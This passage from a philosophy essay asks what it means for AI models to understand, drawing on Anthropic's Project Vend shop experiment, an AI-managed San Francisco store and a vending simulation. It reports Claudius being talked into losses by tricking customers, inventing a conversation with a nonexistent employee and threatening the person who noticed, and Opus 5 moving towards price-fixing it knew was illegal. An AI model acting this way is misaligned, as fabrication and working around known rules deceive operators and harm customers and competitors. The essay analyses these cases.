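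The second phase is some evidence that the newer models had the connection. They set sensible prices for customers who dealt with them in good faith, but still gave in to people who set out to trick them. We can't conclude much from this about the original Claudius, because Anthropic had changed the model, the instructions and the tools at the same time.

The developer needs to know which explanation is right because each calls for a different repair. More training about retail would help a model that lacks the connection, but a forgetful model needs better notes, and developers might have to change what training rewards if the model gives in to pressure. Similarly, a shop owner may only need a checklist for a forgetful shopkeeper, while a shopkeeper that gives in to pressure needs approval from someone customers can't persuade. The AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop experiment was a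 poor choice for this role, since it granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

A practice-based theorist would ask whether Claudius could be bound by the discounts it offered. She might say that an offer binds whoever makes it, so anyone who cannot be bound by an offer does not understand offers. Customers did hold Claudius to its offers by citing discounts it had given to others, and it gave in too easily. But when it sold a cube at a loss, the loss fell on Anthropic's experiment, and the threat of bankruptcy was only a sentence in its instructions. On Fenoglio's version of the criterion, Claudius therefore did not understand what a discount is. We would check this verdict by looking at contracts and at who paid for what. That evidence would not help us predict the next discount, since Claudius's position was much the same in both phases while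 its prices improved a great deal.

### Who answers for the shopkeeper

In Project Vend, Anthropic had developed the model, housed the shop and employed nearly all the customers, so it hardly mattered who was responsible for what. Different parties fill these roles in a shop that Andon Labs later opened in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent that runs on a Claude model and manages two human employees. In August 2026, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) adds that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote.

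If the worker wanted to challenge her dismissal, she would have to go to Andon Labs. The company told reporters that it formally employs everyone in the shop, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Its responsibility for the dismissal depends on its position in a practice, and would be the same even if Luna understood lateness better than any human manager. The practice-based theorist is therefore right to use social practice as the criterion here.

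What Luna understands still affects how much blame the company deserves. If Andon Labs knew that its agent lost track of its own rules and still let it dismiss people without a check, the company would be more to blame than if the lapse had come as a surprise. The tribunal in the Air Canada case similarly faulted the airline for not taking enough care to make its chatbot accurate.

Fenoglio concludes that making such systems behave well depends on designing constraints within human institutions. An episode from the second phase of Project Vend partly supports this. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts in the United States. The chief executive then cancelled the plan and apologised. As Fenoglio's view suggests,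 the correction relied on a person who knew the law, and a company would have been responsible for breaking it. But the warning worked only because the two models could use it, which an ordinary vending machine could not have done. Designers therefore need to know what a system can understand before they decide whether to constrain it with a written rule or a physical barrier such as a lock.

### Whether anyone could wrong the shopkeeper

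On March 31, Claudius made up a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find someone else to restock the shop. The next day, after customers said it could not wear a blazer, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic describes Claudius as "quite irked" and then "alarmed".

If Claudius really felt alarm, that would be a reason to treat it more gently, whether or not it understood discounts. A newborn understands nothing about prices and can't answer for anything she does, but it is wrong to frighten her. So a being can deserve moral consideration while failing both criteria.

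Meeting a criterion for understanding is not enough for moral consideration either. A system could have states that track the cost of a discount and guide its offers, yet feel nothing. Normative standing is an even worse guide, because other people can withhold it. Slave owners refused to treat the people they enslaved as equals who could hold them to account, but those people still deserved moral consideration. If consideration depended on standing, the owners could have made their conduct acceptable by refusing to recognise their victims.

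Some philosophers base moral consideration on the capacity to act for reasons instead of the capacity to feel. Understanding matters more on their view, since nobody can act for a reason without at least partly grasping it. They would still need to show that Claudius had aims of its own that others could frustrate, and neither a representation of a discount nor a place in the market shows that. Understanding is most closely linked to moral consideration if it requires experience. Chen and colleagues note that anyone who tried to build this kind of understanding would have to ask what we owe to sentient machines. But then the experience is what matters morally, and someone would have to establish that a model had it before attributing understanding to the model.

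Understanding may still affect what a being can suffer. Unlike a baby, a customer who understands a promise can feel let down when her order doesn't arrive. Understanding can therefore be relevant to how we should treat a being that already deserves consideration.

### One criterion for every use

With people, we can use one word for all these purposes because the things it conveys usually go together. A shop assistant who understands discounts will generally charge the right price, handle an unusual customer and be able to explain herself when she makes a mistake. That is a reason to want one criterion for machines too, so that "understands" still implies what it does for people.

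Claudius shows the problem with using one criterion for every attribution. Under the practice-based criterion, a shop owner who was told that a system had come to understand pricing would learn nothing about what prices to expect. An unhappy customer given the same report would learn nothing about where to complain if the internal-state criterion applied instead.

An internal-state theorist can reasonably reply that the customer is asking about liability, not understanding. A practice-based theorist can likewise reply that the owner is asking an engineering question about reliability, which engineers can answer without speaking of understanding.

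### Dennett's view

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett would have rejected both criteria in favor of a single standard. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes how we can predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. In his view, if this strategy works reliably and well, the thing really has those beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact about whether it does. He excluded objects such as a lectern, because we already know it will stay put and gain nothing by saying it believes it is in the right place.

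On this view, Claudius understood discounts if saying so helps to predict what it does. Assuming that it wanted a profit and understood discounts predicts its behavior poorly. Assuming that it wanted to please whoever was writing to it works much better, because that fits the discount codes, the free cube, the "excellent point" reply and the reporter's zero prices. It fits less well with Claudius's refusals when employees tried to order sensitive items. Still, to please customers in this way Claudius had to treat lower prices as something they wanted, so Dennett could credit it with some understanding of discounts.

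Predictions of this kind may not carry over to the next model. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation that Andon Labs runs. A prediction, based on Project Vend, that Claude would hand out refunds as a shopkeeper would have been badly wrong here, though part of the difference may be due to the simulation.

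An internal-state theorist will object that two explanations can fit the same behaviour. Perhaps Claudius didn't know that discounts lose money, or perhaps it knew and gave them anyway to please people. Dennett held that when two interpretations predict equally well, no further fact makes one of them right. But these two interpretations predict different results on the written exercise, where there is no customer to please, so Dennett would have had a reason to run it. Someone who follows Dennett can also use evidence from inside the model to choose between predictions. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes this mechanistic approach from behavioural interpretability, which studies a system's inputs and outputs.

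The disagreement is about what such findings are evidence for. Block's machine, which takes its replies from a stored list of conversations, would converse just like a person. It would therefore be as predictable as one, and Dennett's standard seems to imply that it understands. Dennett thought examples like this showed little because nobody could ever build such a machine. That reply defends his standard as a working rule for real systems, but it doesn't explain why finding the stored list would change our minds about whether the machine understands.

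### Redesigning the concept

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, propose asking what people need the concept of understanding for and then changing it to meet that need, instead of asking whether the existing concept fits language models. They think people need it mainly to guide trust, and they argue that nobody can do this without it. Their example is a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient and receives an unexpected diagnosis.

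1. The doctor has to decide how far to trust the diagnosis.
2. Describing the model as a pattern-matcher doesn't help, because the description is equally true when the model is wrong.
3. A score of 95% on a medical test doesn't tell her about this patient. To find the model's record on similar patients she would have to know which patients are similar, and that depends on the disease she is trying to identify.
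4. So she has to ask how the model reached its answer, for example whether it responds to the causes of the disease or only to superficial cues.
5. Philosophers describe understanding in just these terms, so she is asking whether the model understands, even if she avoids the word.

This answers the practice-based theorist who would leave reliability to the engineers, because if Queloz and Beckmann are right, the engineers will need a concept very like understanding. But the third step is too strong, because doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, based on their experience with other patients. The doctor may also be able to order a blood test that settles the diagnosis. The argument works best when the case is unusual and nobody can check the answer in time, which is also when people are most tempted to ask a machine.

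Queloz and Beckmann then ask which parts of the concept of understanding to keep. When a person explains something well, we expect that she can apply it, and we are usually right. Queloz and Beckmann think we should drop this expectation for language models, because models mix good and poor mechanisms, and the mechanism that produced a good explanation may not produce the next answer.

On their revised concept, a model understands a subject to the extent that it has *sound circuitry* for that subject, uses the circuitry when it should, and has its answers controlled by it. Circuitry is sound if its structure roughly matches the relevant parts of the subject, so that it would reliably give correct answers if it were in control. They cite an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver results. The model suggested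 asking about visual disturbances, a symptom of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Researchers found a feature for preeclampsia that linked the symptoms to the suggestion. When they suppressed it, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fitted a rival diagnosis.

The revised concept suits Claudius well. The model's sensible reply about the 99% doesn't show that it understood discounts, and it may have had sound circuitry for them even though it went back to discount codes. To decide whether it understood them, we would have to find out which mechanisms controlled its offers. A shop owner can't do that herself, so she would depend on the developer or an independent laboratory.

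Even then, an owner needs to know more than whether a model understands before trusting it to run a shop. TechRepublic reports that in the Vending-Bench simulation, Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices with competitors could break American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Queloz and Beckmann are concerned with whether to believe a model's answers, and their concept would not warn an owner about a model that knows a rule and works around it.

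The result of Queloz and Beckmann's method also depends on which function they start from. Someone who thought the main function of "understands" was to identify who can answer for a claim could use the same method and arrive at Fenoglio's criterion. Queloz and Beckmann make a good case that people need a concept for guiding trust, but not that people need only one concept of understanding.

### Saying which sense is meant

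Pluralists accept several senses of "understands" as legitimate and ask speakers to say which one they mean. Chen and colleagues, whose framework allows for this, suggest matching the sense to the purpose. If we want a system only as a tool, its abilities may matter most, whereas researchers who study the system itself may care more about its internal workings. For a system used as a therapist or companion, history and experience may matter too. A pluralist could report that the second-phase Claudius could price goods sensibly, that nobody knows which mechanisms controlled its offers, and that it was not answerable for those offers. These statements are consistent, and together they are more useful than a yes or a no.

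One objection is that pluralism turns a real disagreement into a verbal one. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One cites its internal representations, another its test results, a third its history and a fourth its experience or lack of it. If each specifies which sense of "understanding" she means, all four may be right, and the argument ends. Yet they seemed to be arguing about something important, such as whether the system should be allowed to prescribe drugs.

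The pluralist can borrow a test from the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested that people who suspect a dispute is verbal should stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree. The four scientists probably would, because choosing a label doesn't settle whether good test results are enough to let a machine treat patients. Two managers who argued about whether Claudius understood discounts would probably still disagree too. One might say that limiting discounts would stop the losses, and the other that customers would find another way to get their money back. That is a real disagreement, and the tripled refunds are evidence for the second manager.

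This test may leave open whether the practice-based and internal senses of understanding are independent. People often hold someone responsible because they think she grasped what she was doing. If the practice-based sense depends on the internal one in this way, listing the two side by side would hide that dependence. Pluralists can accept it, because they ask speakers to say which sense they mean and don't claim that every sense is equally basic.

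Specifying the sense of "understands" matters most when someone is selling something. If a company advertises an AI shopkeeper that "understands your customers", a buyer may expect it to set sensible prices and handle a customer who cites a fake rule, and may expect the company to pay if the shopkeeper fails. Sales figures could support the claim about prices. The claim about fake rules would need tests with dishonest customers and preferably evidence from inside the model. Whether the company must pay depends on the contract.
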